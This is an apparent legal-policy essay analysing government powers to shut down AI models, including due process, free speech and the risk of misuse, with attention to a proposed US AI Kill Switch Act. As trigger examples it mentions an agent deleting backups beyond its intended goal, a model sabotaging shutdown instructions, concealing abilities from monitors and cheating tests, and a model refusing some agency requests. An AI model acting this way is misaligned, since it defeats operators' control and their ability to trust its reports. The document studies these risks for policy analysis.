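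These cases show that the government can sometimes act before holding a hearing without violating the Constitution, but they apply only partly to software. Shutting down a model is easier to justify than destroying poultry in one respect, because a developer that has preserved the weights can switch the model back on. But the evidence may be harder to interpret. An inspector can smell rotten chicken, while officials who say that a model concealed an intention are relying on logs and test results that specialists may read differently. Mines and banks also operate under permits or charters whose conditions they know in advance, and AI developers hold no such licence. A single order to one developer can also affect customers all over the world.

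Urgency is a bigger problem for the bill. In *Fuentes*, the Court said its earlier emergency cases shared several features, including "a special need for very prompt action" and an official applying a narrowly drawn statute. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order once a covered incident *has occurred*, without requiring a finding that the danger continues. A judge could read that requirement into the rule that an order must be proportionate to the incident's "immediacy". But if the incident is over and the fault has been repaired, the government would find little support in the emergency cases.

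### The AI Kill Switch Act's timetable

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company that received a shutdown order at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027, would have until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary for reconsideration. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days, until the following Monday, to decide, and failure to decide by then would count as a refusal. The company could ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order until 30 April, 60 days after it was issued.

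Forty-eight hours is very little time to investigate a new kind of failure. The Secretary would be reconsidering their own order, and could refuse the petition without giving a reason by not replying. Treating silence as a refusal does help the company in one way, because the Secretary cannot keep the case out of court by leaving the petition unanswered.

The 60 days are a filing deadline, and the bill makes reconsideration optional, so a company could go to court on the first afternoon. But it probably couldn't seek reconsideration at the same time, because the D.C. Circuit generally treats a lawsuit as premature while the same party has a request for reconsideration pending at the agency. A company that petitioned the Secretary on Wednesday might therefore lose up to five more days before a judge could review the order.

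The bill sets no deadline for the court's own decision. Its ban on automatic pauses covers only the petition to the Secretary, so the court could still use its general power to suspend an agency's order during a case. The company would have to persuade the judges that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm, and that the public interest did not weigh against a suspension. That would be hard when a security official had just declared an emergency after consulting the Director of National Intelligence.

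Much would then depend on how far judges deferred to the government. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, draws on Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War to argue that courts must distinguish genuine national-security judgments from pretextual ones. A developer would also cite *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), in which a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government would reply that it could not prepare evidence for a developer while an agent was attacking a hospital. That would be a fair reason to withhold the evidence for the first day or two, but a poor one after a month.

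### The price of defiance

A company that ignored the order until the last day for going to court could owe up to $1.2 billion, which is 60 days at the maximum of $20 million a day. The Secretary could impose the penalty only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider the company's culpability, previous violations, and any good-faith efforts to comply. A company would therefore get this hearing only after it had lost the use of its model.

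The higher maximum also covers the duties that come with an order, so a company that stopped its model promptly could still face it for failing to preserve the activity data or notify users. However, the bill exempts trivial violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

Penalties this large can themselves raise a due process problem. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state may not set penalties so severe that companies dare not test a law in court. The bill probably survives that objection, because a company can obey the order and sue at the same time. The Court accepted a comparable arrangement for mine safety in *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994), where fines became payable only after full review. The AI Kill Switch Act is less clear than the mining law, since it provides for court review of the order but has no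 separate clause on reviewing the fine. It also leaves open whether a company would still owe the fine if the court later found the order unlawful.

A company would face the $1.2 billion penalty for keeping a model running in defiance of the government, not for appealing. If it shuts the model down and appeals, it risks no fine, but it could easily lose more in sales than it would have paid in penalties.

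### Whether a company could disprove a "loss of control"

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* presents the vagueness objection as a practical problem. It is simple for a law to authorize an emergency shutdown, but someone has to know what evidence would justify one. The trigger based on deaths or economic damage is fairly easy to apply because lawyers would have evidence to cite. The loss-of-control trigger is much harder to apply because it depends on what a system's "goal" was.

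Suppose a retailer tells a coding agent to cut its cloud-computing costs, and the agent deletes old backups that the retailer wanted to keep. This happens during ordinary work rather than a test, and the underlying model cost more than $100 million to train. The company would say that the agent pursued the intended goal of lowering costs but chose a bad way to reach it. An official could say that the agent's goal was to minimize spending whatever happened to the data, which nobody intended. Both descriptions fit the logs, and the bill does not define "goal", so there is no obvious way to decide whether the agent pursued an unintended one. Almost any serious mistake by an agent can be described in these two ways.

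Another problem is the word "or" in the bill's reference to a goal that the "developer or operator" did not intend. If a criminal tells an agent to steal passwords, the criminal, as operator, intended the theft, but the developer did not. If it is enough that one of them did not intend the goal, all misuse counts as loss of control, and so does a successful jailbreak. The sponsors can hardly have wanted that, since the bill treats loss of control and misuse as different things.

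A court would probably read the clause in light of its more serious examples and decide that it doesn't cover the lost backups. A worldwide shutdown would also be a disproportionate response to them. But the company would have to rely on a judge to reach these conclusions weeks after an official, with no narrower text to follow, had already ordered the shutdown.

Vagueness alone would probably not make the bill unconstitutional. A law is too vague if it does not give people fair notice of what it requires or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation because companies can study the rules and ask officials to clarify them. A company under an emergency order also has some notice, because the order specifies what it must do and the company is fined only if it disobeys.

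The objection is stronger against the duty to report covered incidents within 15 days, because the company has to decide for itself what counts, and a wrong guess could cost it $2 million a day. The loose definition also strengthens the case for more procedure under *Mathews*, because it makes mistakes more likely. The Secretary could reduce the problem with guidance. However, "covered incident" is the definition that most needs work, and the bill's instruction to update definitions every year covers only "covered entity" and "covered technology".

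### Customers and users

The company would tell users how an order might affect them, but the bill gives users no chance to respond. Only the company can petition the Secretary or go to the D.C. Circuit.

A customer that lost a model it depended on would have suffered a real injury, the basic requirement for standing in federal court. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, could describe its losses in detail. Two Supreme Court decisions would still be obstacles for a customer. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's certification, and residents who would have to move demanded a hearing. The Court held that due process did not entitle them to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), consumers tried to challenge federal orders on milk prices.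 The statute let milk handlers seek review and did not mention consumers, so the Court inferred that Congress had meant to exclude them.

The government would draw the same inference from the AI Kill Switch Act. A customer could argue that the milk case was different because handlers and consumers both had a stake in every order, so a handler could be expected to sue. The customer would add that a developer facing a shutdown order might settle to protect its relations with officials, which is roughly what happened in June, when Anthropic negotiated and Legion sued. The argument is reasonable, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that allows customers to seek review.

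The omission raises a concern beyond fairness to customers, because customers have many of the facts that officials lack. A developer knows what its model did, but it may not know that a clinic or a water company will fail without the model. Under *Mathews*, one reason for a hearing is to bring out such facts.

### Review in California and the United Kingdom

The Governor of California's November announcement described the proposed shutdown power in half a sentence and did not mention a hearing, standard of proof or appeal. A company could still petition a California court for a writ of mandate, the ordinary way to challenge state officials, and the Fourteenth Amendment would apply. But if the shutdown power relies on those general rules, the company would have to find out how fast they work in the middle of an emergency.

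According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story first published by CalMatters, the proposed shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone awry. If legislators, who can introduce bills from 7 December, wrote that condition into law, officials would have to ask a company to contain its system before ordering a shutdown. The company would then learn the officials' concerns and could respond, even if the exchange lasted only an hour.

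The British proposal is much more detailed. Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines that risk as a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to human life, large-scale disruption of essential services, or significant damage to national security.

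This trigger is narrower than the American loss-of-control clause, because it requires both an actual compromise and a grave danger. It is also narrower than Sobel's own account. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he told the House of Commons that the power would be available where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong" and would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. Merely developing a system does not compromise anyone's network, so the text as drafted would not cover it.

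After giving a direction, the minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could confirm, vary or cancel the government's requirements and order compensation, a remedy missing from the American bill. But the amendment expressly provides this court route only for a separate set of enforcement powers, which ministers could use when they suspect that a data centre operator has broken the regulations, and not for the shutdown direction itself. An operator that obeyed immediately would therefore have no stated right to apply for compensation, even though one suspected of an offence would. This is surely a drafting mistake. An operator that obeyed could still seek ordinary judicial review, which is open to anyone with a sufficient interest in a minister's decision, so a British customer might get into court more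 easily than an American one.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version in the House of Lords that he called a "vital safety net". Neither version is likely to become law. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report that the Cabinet Office opposed the idea because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That objection is about whether the power would work, not whether it would be fair.

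The same government has also proposed amendments that would let a minister order a company connected with essential services to stop using a supplier's goods or services on national-security grounds (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Those could presumably include a hosted AI model. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, consult both the company and the supplier first where practicable, and allow a reasonable time for any positive step. On paper, this is more notice than the AI Kill Switch Act gives. But the minister could skip the consultation if it would harm national security, and there would be no duty to send the supplier a copy of the order (Martin, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, 2026), so a supplier might lose its customers without learning why.

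### Expiry, approval by a judge and a standard of evidence

The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify when an order ends. A company that took three months to repair its model would have missed both the 48-hour and 60-day windows, and the bill gives it no formal way to ask for the order to be lifted. It could ask informally and sue if refused, but the lawsuit would have to rely on general administrative law.

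Automatic expiry would fix this. The mining law ended a closure after 30 days unless officials held a hearing. If a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it lapses after at most 14 days unless the court extends it. The British supplier amendments also include a 28-day limit, but it applies to urgent regulations that decide which companies can receive directions. The directions themselves do not lapse when the regulations do. If shutdown orders expired automatically, a model might come back online while it was still unsafe because someone missed a deadline. Allowing the government to renew an order would address that risk, as long as it had to show each time that the danger continued.

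Rapid approval by a judge would address the lack of a neutral decision-maker. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* quotes Mike Litvinenko, a technology executive, who would give the power to a public body with "a clear evidentiary standard and court oversight". The judge could rule after the shutdown. US surveillance law already lets the Attorney General begin emergency wiretapping of suspected foreign agents and apply to a court within seven days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could also wait up to seven days for the Secretary's answer, so Congress could require a judge's approval at that point without delaying any shutdown. The government would then have to justify its order, instead of the company having to find grounds to challenge it. Judges may know little about AI, but the same is true of the appeals judges who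 would review the order anyway, and a court can appoint its own technical expert.

A standard of evidence would give the judge a test to apply, since the bill requires only that the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred. Sobel's "reasonable grounds" would be a sensible threshold for the first few days, when little is known, and a stricter one could apply to renewals. The government could publish the standard without publishing the evidence, since the evidence might show attackers how to repeat the incident. Under the bill, nonpublic information that companies submit is already exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The developer would still need to see the unclassified evidence, as *Ralls* requires. A written record of the Secretary's reasons would let a court check whether the Secretary had them at the time or thought of them afterwards.

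Of these repairs, requiring a judge's approval within a week would help most, because it answers the strongest part of the due process objection without slowing the first response. Expiry matters more as the weeks pass. Even with both, customers who had lost access to the model would have no say unless the judge deciding on renewal could also hear from them.

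## Whether shutting down a model restricts free expression

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", a rule that also binds the states. Critics argue that a shutdown order violates this rule because people use AI models to look things up, test arguments and write. Defenders reply that an official who stops a dangerous machine is regulating conduct rather than speech. The stronger case depends partly on whose speech the order affects, but mostly on why the official issued it.

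### Four speech interests

Shutting down a model could affect its developer's freedom to publish code or weights and to choose what the model says. It could also affect the model's outputs and users' freedom to receive information and to write with the model.

Shutting down a hosted model barely restricts publication, because the company keeps the weights and can still publish its research. The free-expression objection would be strong if officials told a developer not to post weights online, or to take them down.

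Developers also decide how a model talks. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of the trade group NetChoice gave the examples of whether a model has a sense of humour and how firmly it contradicts a user who is wrong. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is a form of speech, which suggests that choices about how a model talks may be too. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that some of a developer's choices are expressive but many are not. A full shutdown stops all of them, though usually not because an official objects to how the model talks.

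A model has no constitutional rights of its own, but Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that its outputs are speech. Users may not need to establish this, because the Supreme Court has long protected the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist mail from the post office before receiving it. The law violated the addressees' rights, even though the senders included foreign governments with doubtful claims to free speech.

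Users also write with these models, and the Supreme Court has protected the tools of writing. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), it struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used.

A shutdown burdens users' interests more than the other three, but the size of the burden depends on what else they can use. In June, Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept running, so most users lost a better tool but could still write. People who speak a language that only one model handles well would lose far more if that model went offline.

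### Code as speech

American courts first considered whether software is speech in disputes over encryption. In the 1990s, the government required a licence to export encryption programs and treated posting one online as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written such a program as a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish its source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course.

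In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers express scientific ideas in source code. It found the licence rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion without prompt court review. Those rules were part of the Export Administration Regulations, which Lutnick cited 27 years later. But the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

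*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit. The judges agreed that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that the government may regulate what code does for a substantial enough reason.

The government would rely most on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the order targeted what the program did on a computer, regardless of what it communicated to readers.

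All three cases were about publishing, so they help a developer who wants to release weights more than one whose servers must stop. The comparison is imperfect even for release, because nobody reads a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, although researchers do study them. If a court accepted that weights are speech, the government could still restrict their function under *Corley*.

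A developer could also object that a duty to build in a shutdown capability forces it to write code against its will. Apple argued something similar in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone. The FBI found another way in, and no appeals court ruled on the argument. The argument is weak against a shutdown mandate because writing an off switch doesn't require the developer to express an opinion.

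### AI output in court

The best-known ruling on AI output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III had killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company that made it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as it protects books and films. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The title of the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, overstates the ruling. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it (Dobson Santiago 2026, *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law-review article).

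In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The judge applied the ordinary rules for public figures, which come from the First Amendment, without deciding whether a chatbot's words are speech.

The most relevant dispute of 2026 concerns a single function of a model. A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August bars software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days earlier, calling the law a "content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression" in its complaint, as quoted by CBS News. The Minnesota Attorney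 General replies in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" that spread such images.

On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification law because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and he left the First Amendment question undecided (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026)). On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement until it decides xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order without reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). Appeals judges normally consider who is likely to win before they grant such a pause, so they may have some sympathy for xAI's case, but we can't tell from the order which of its arguments they favored.

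American courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. A challenger to a shutdown order would do better to lead with users' rights, which Conway accepted even though she doubted that the output itself was speech.

### A closed newspaper and a closed bookshop

A prior restraint is an official order that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust such orders more than punishment after publication, because the public never gets to judge the blocked speech. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a newspaper for printing scandalous articles. The Court allowed film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) only if the censor went to court quickly and carried the burden of proof.

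A shutdown order also blocks words that a model has not yet produced. If judges treated such an order as a prior restraint, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably fail the *Freedman* test because it leaves the company, rather than the government, to start the lawsuit. The June 2026 order would look worse because it made Anthropic apply for a licence without giving the criteria for approval, and the 2018 export-control law exempts such decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

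The government would cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because the closure had nothing to do with the books and the owner could sell them elsewhere. Shutting down a model because it is attacking a power company looks more like closing that bookshop than like stopping the newspaper in *Near*.

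The reason for a restriction also determines how strictly a court reviews it. The Supreme Court explained in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that a rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny that most laws fail. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which it survives if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. A rule with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people said, or adopted it because it disagreed with their message.

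### The TikTok precedent

*TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* is the closest precedent for a shutdown on national-security grounds. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The app had 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case.

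In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and acknowledged that closing the platform would burden users' expression "in a non-trivial way". It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, which has nothing to do with what anyone posts. Officials had also feared that China would secretly manipulate the videos people saw, a reason much more closely related to content. The Court avoided ruling on that reason by finding that Congress would have passed the law over the data alone.

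Suppose an agent running on a hosted model is breaking into hospital networks, and the Secretary of Homeland Security orders the developer to shut down the whole model, which 50 million Americans use. Because the Secretary's reason is the break-ins, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Protecting hospitals is an important interest, judges give "substantial respect" to officials' informed judgments about national security, and the government does not have to use the least restrictive method.

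The company's best argument would be that cutting off 50 million people burdens far more speech than necessary if suspending one account would end the attack. The government had an answer to a similar point in *TikTok*, because the app's ordinary operation under Chinese control created the data problem, but it would lack that answer here. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could also keep a model offline even after it was repaired, whereas TikTok could return once ByteDance had given up control.

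The June 2026 order is harder to defend under *TikTok*. The Court called the TikTok law content-neutral partly because the company could not escape it by changing its speech. Anthropic was able to bring Fable back after adding a classifier that blocks more requests, so a judge could conclude that the government's real concern was what Fable told people.

Lutnick's letter also had nothing comparable to the record and process behind the TikTok law. Congress passed that law after years of official investigation and failed negotiations, gave ByteDance 270 days to comply, and left a public record strong enough that the justices did not need the classified evidence. Anthropic is an American company, whereas the Court's main reason for treating TikTok differently was a foreign adversary's control over it. The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision and said any other speaker would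 need a separate inquiry.

The government would answer that the letter restricted only foreign persons, and that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. On this view, Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. That answer would be weaker if Lutnick did tell Amodei that the aim was to take the model offline. It also leaves out foreigners living in the United States, who do have free-speech rights.

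### The informational-materials exemption

TikTok had defeated an earlier ban without relying on the First Amendment. In 2020, President Trump used the main US sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), to prohibit transactions with the app, and two federal courts blocked him for exceeding his powers. They relied on the Berman Amendment of 1988, which stops presidents from using IEEPA to control trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. Congress wanted Americans to be able to exchange ideas even with countries under sanctions. The plaintiffs in one case were TikTok creators, so users have already won in court using this exemption.

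Legion LegalTech took the same approach in June. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the order, Legion's complaint argues that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. The argument was clever because a court could have accepted it without deciding whether a chatbot's words are constitutionally protected speech. But Lutnick's letter relied on the 2018 export-control law, which has no exemption for informational materials, so Legion would first have had to persuade the court that the sanctions law limited his order.

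Timing would also have been a problem, because the Treasury Department's rules protect only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction. A chatbot writes its answer after the user asks, and although the model exists beforehand, the user never receives it. Legion could have replied that the 2020 judges applied the exemption to TikTok even though its users were constantly uploading new videos.

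The export regulations have a parallel exception for published software, which the Harvard Law Review essay calls a "plausible out" for Anthropic. That seems generous, because although anyone could subscribe to Fable, Anthropic only sold access and never distributed the software. The exception fits much better when a developer has posted a model's weights for everyone to download.

### Right-to-compute laws

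Some state legislators have tried to protect computing more directly. In April 2025, Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute", according to the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks that supports these laws. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources and infringe rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies to algorithms and machine learning as well as hardware.

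The bill that the Montana Legislature first considered also contained a shutdown duty. Anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human operators within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to test a plan each year for running the facility without AI. The bill listed the ability to shut such systems down as a compelling interest. Legislators later removed all these provisions. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) now requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system.

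Montana law therefore neither requires nor forbids an off switch. A state official who wanted to stop a model would need a strong reason and a narrow order. The Act's list of compelling interests is not exhaustive, however, and stopping an attack on the electricity grid would surely qualify. The Act binds only state and local government and expressly leaves federal law unchanged, so it would not have affected the June order and would not obstruct the AI Kill Switch Act.

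Other states have moved more slowly. An Ohio House committee has reported out the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which counts the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure as a compelling interest. Officials could use that phrase to justify shutting down a model that attacks a water plant, but a company could also use it to resist an order to shut down a model the plant depends on. New Hampshire's bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

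### When the conduct reply fails

The claim that a shutdown regulates conduct rather than speech is most persuasive for agents. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the September panel how the First Amendment would apply to an agent that buys the wrong airline tickets. Presumably it would barely apply. An agent that types commands into a stranger's server produces text, but it uses that text to break in.

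Most of the incidents covered by the AI Kill Switch Act involve conduct or deception. Sabotaging a shutdown instruction, for example, is conduct. A model may conceal an ability from a monitor using only words, but governments routinely punish false reports to inspectors, and the public loses no information when a model stops lying to its monitor.

The reply gets weaker when the danger comes from what a model tells people. *Corley* supports a restriction on working attack code, since a computer can run it at once. It offers less support for restricting plain-English instructions for growing a pathogen, because a person has to read them, understand them and decide to act. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful negotiation, although it treated the ban as a restriction on content. An order to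 block a narrow class of dangerous instructions might likewise survive. An order to shut down the whole model would be much harder to defend if a filter could block those answers.

A shutdown trigger based on deaths can also depend on what a model says. If ten people killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them, the Secretary could call that unintended conduct by the system. Dobson Santiago would allow regulation of how a chatbot works but protect the ideas it conveys, so a company could be liable for releasing a sexualized chatbot to children without checking their ages. He concedes that the line between the two is fragile. If a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the design is faulty because of what the chatbot says.

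The argument that a shutdown regulates conduct rather than speech fails when officials act because of a model's opinions. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI blamed a faulty update. An official might invoke the loss-of-control clause by arguing that Grok had pursued a goal its developer did not intend. But the First Amendment protects hateful opinions, and shutting down a model for expressing them would be viewpoint censorship, which courts almost never allow. Any government could use the same power to enforce its own views. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a commentator, Branum, imagines a rule that chatbots may only say things that recognize two genders.

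Congress could specify in a shutdown law that lawful expression alone is never a covered incident. Even then, an official who privately objected to a model's politics could cite a security risk. A court that found such a motive would apply strict scrutiny, but the company would have to prove the motive, probably while its model was offline.

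## Whether governments would misuse the power

An official who dislikes a company's politics, or its model's answers, can often find a security reason to act against the company. Critics of shutdown mandates expect officials to do this because the power is broad, political appointees would hold it, and governments have abused comparable powers before. Defenders can accept most of this argument and still favour a mandate, because officials already have ways to take a model offline and a new law might restrain them.

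### A broad power held by appointees

An official could easily find a pretext to act against a company, since the definition of a covered incident is loose enough to include a coding agent that cheats on its tests. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives also gives a hostile Secretary of Homeland Security other ways to single out a company. When updating the definitions each year, the Secretary could consider any factor he or she "determines relevant", and a small change to the revenue floor could bring in one company and leave out its rival. The Secretary would have to make that change by rule, which normally means inviting public comment and defending the result in court, so people would notice. An investigation could draw less attention, because the Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony without first finding that an incident had occurred. A company under investigation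 can lose customers even if no order follows.

The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, along with the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, through whom the Secretary would act, and the two officials whom the Secretary must consult. In November 2020, President Trump dismissed the agency's first director, Christopher Krebs, after Krebs vouched for the security of that month's election. One argument for still giving emergency powers to appointees is that Congress can question them and voters can punish the president who chose them. A technical agency that answered to nobody could also abuse the power. The critics are right about who would hold the power, but their objection mainly supports checks from outside the executive branch.

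### Suspending accounts over the terms of service

One of the four capabilities that the AI Kill Switch Act would require concerns individual people. A company would have to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that it or the Secretary thinks might cause a covered incident, break the law, or breach the company's terms of service.

The power can be used before anyone has broken a rule, because a risk is enough. "Law" is not limited to serious crimes or to federal law. A "use pattern" could be a technical signature, such as thousands of automated attempts to log in to other people's servers, but it could also be a subject that people ask about.

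The reference to terms of service is the strangest part, because companies write these terms and can ban things that the government cannot. Some AI companies have barred the use of their models for political campaigning, which the First Amendment protects. If a Secretary identified an opposition candidate's volunteers as likely to break such a term, the government would use a private contract to target speech that it could not prohibit by law.

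On its own, however, the clause requires a company only to have the technical ability to suspend people, and does not oblige it to suspend everyone the Secretary names. The Secretary might try to add that obligation when writing the rules, but a company could object that Congress had asked only for the ability.

Informal pressure is a more realistic worry. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. It could not ban books, but distributors withdrew the listed titles anyway, and the Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. An AI company might well comply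 too if its regulator sent it a list of accounts to cut off. The users would struggle to prove why they had lost access. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts lacked standing to sue, because they could not trace the removals to the officials rather than to the platforms' own policies.

Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, an emergency order may include "any of the actions" on the list of required capabilities. The Secretary could then compel a company to suspend accounts, including accounts that pose only a risk of breaching the company's terms. The order must be proportionate, but the bill does not require any link between the incident and the suspended accounts.

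Suppose a logistics firm's agent wipes shipping records and causes $100 million in losses. The Secretary could reasonably order the developer to suspend that firm's account. Now suppose the order also covers 3,000 people who are using the same model to organize a protest at the port, because some of them may trespass. A court would probably find that part disproportionate. But the bill lets only the company challenge the order, and the company might rather lose 3,000 customers than fight the department.

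Deleting the clause would be a mistake, because suspending a few accounts is often the mildest way to stop an attack. Without that option, an official might shut down the model for everyone. A better amendment would remove the reference to terms of service and let the Secretary order suspensions only for accounts connected with the incident.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The company's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That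 autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". AEI, a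 think tank, quotes a judge's observation that this ban would disqualify a defence contractor for using Claude in its customer-service chatbot.

Under Secretary Emil Michael later set out the Pentagon's justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The government did have a case. Armed forces need to know that their software will work in combat, and they can't easily see why a large model behaves as it does. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic told officials in December to call in real time if they needed an exception to its restrictions, which would be very hard for a commander under fire. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease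 Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He supported the Pentagon in court on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

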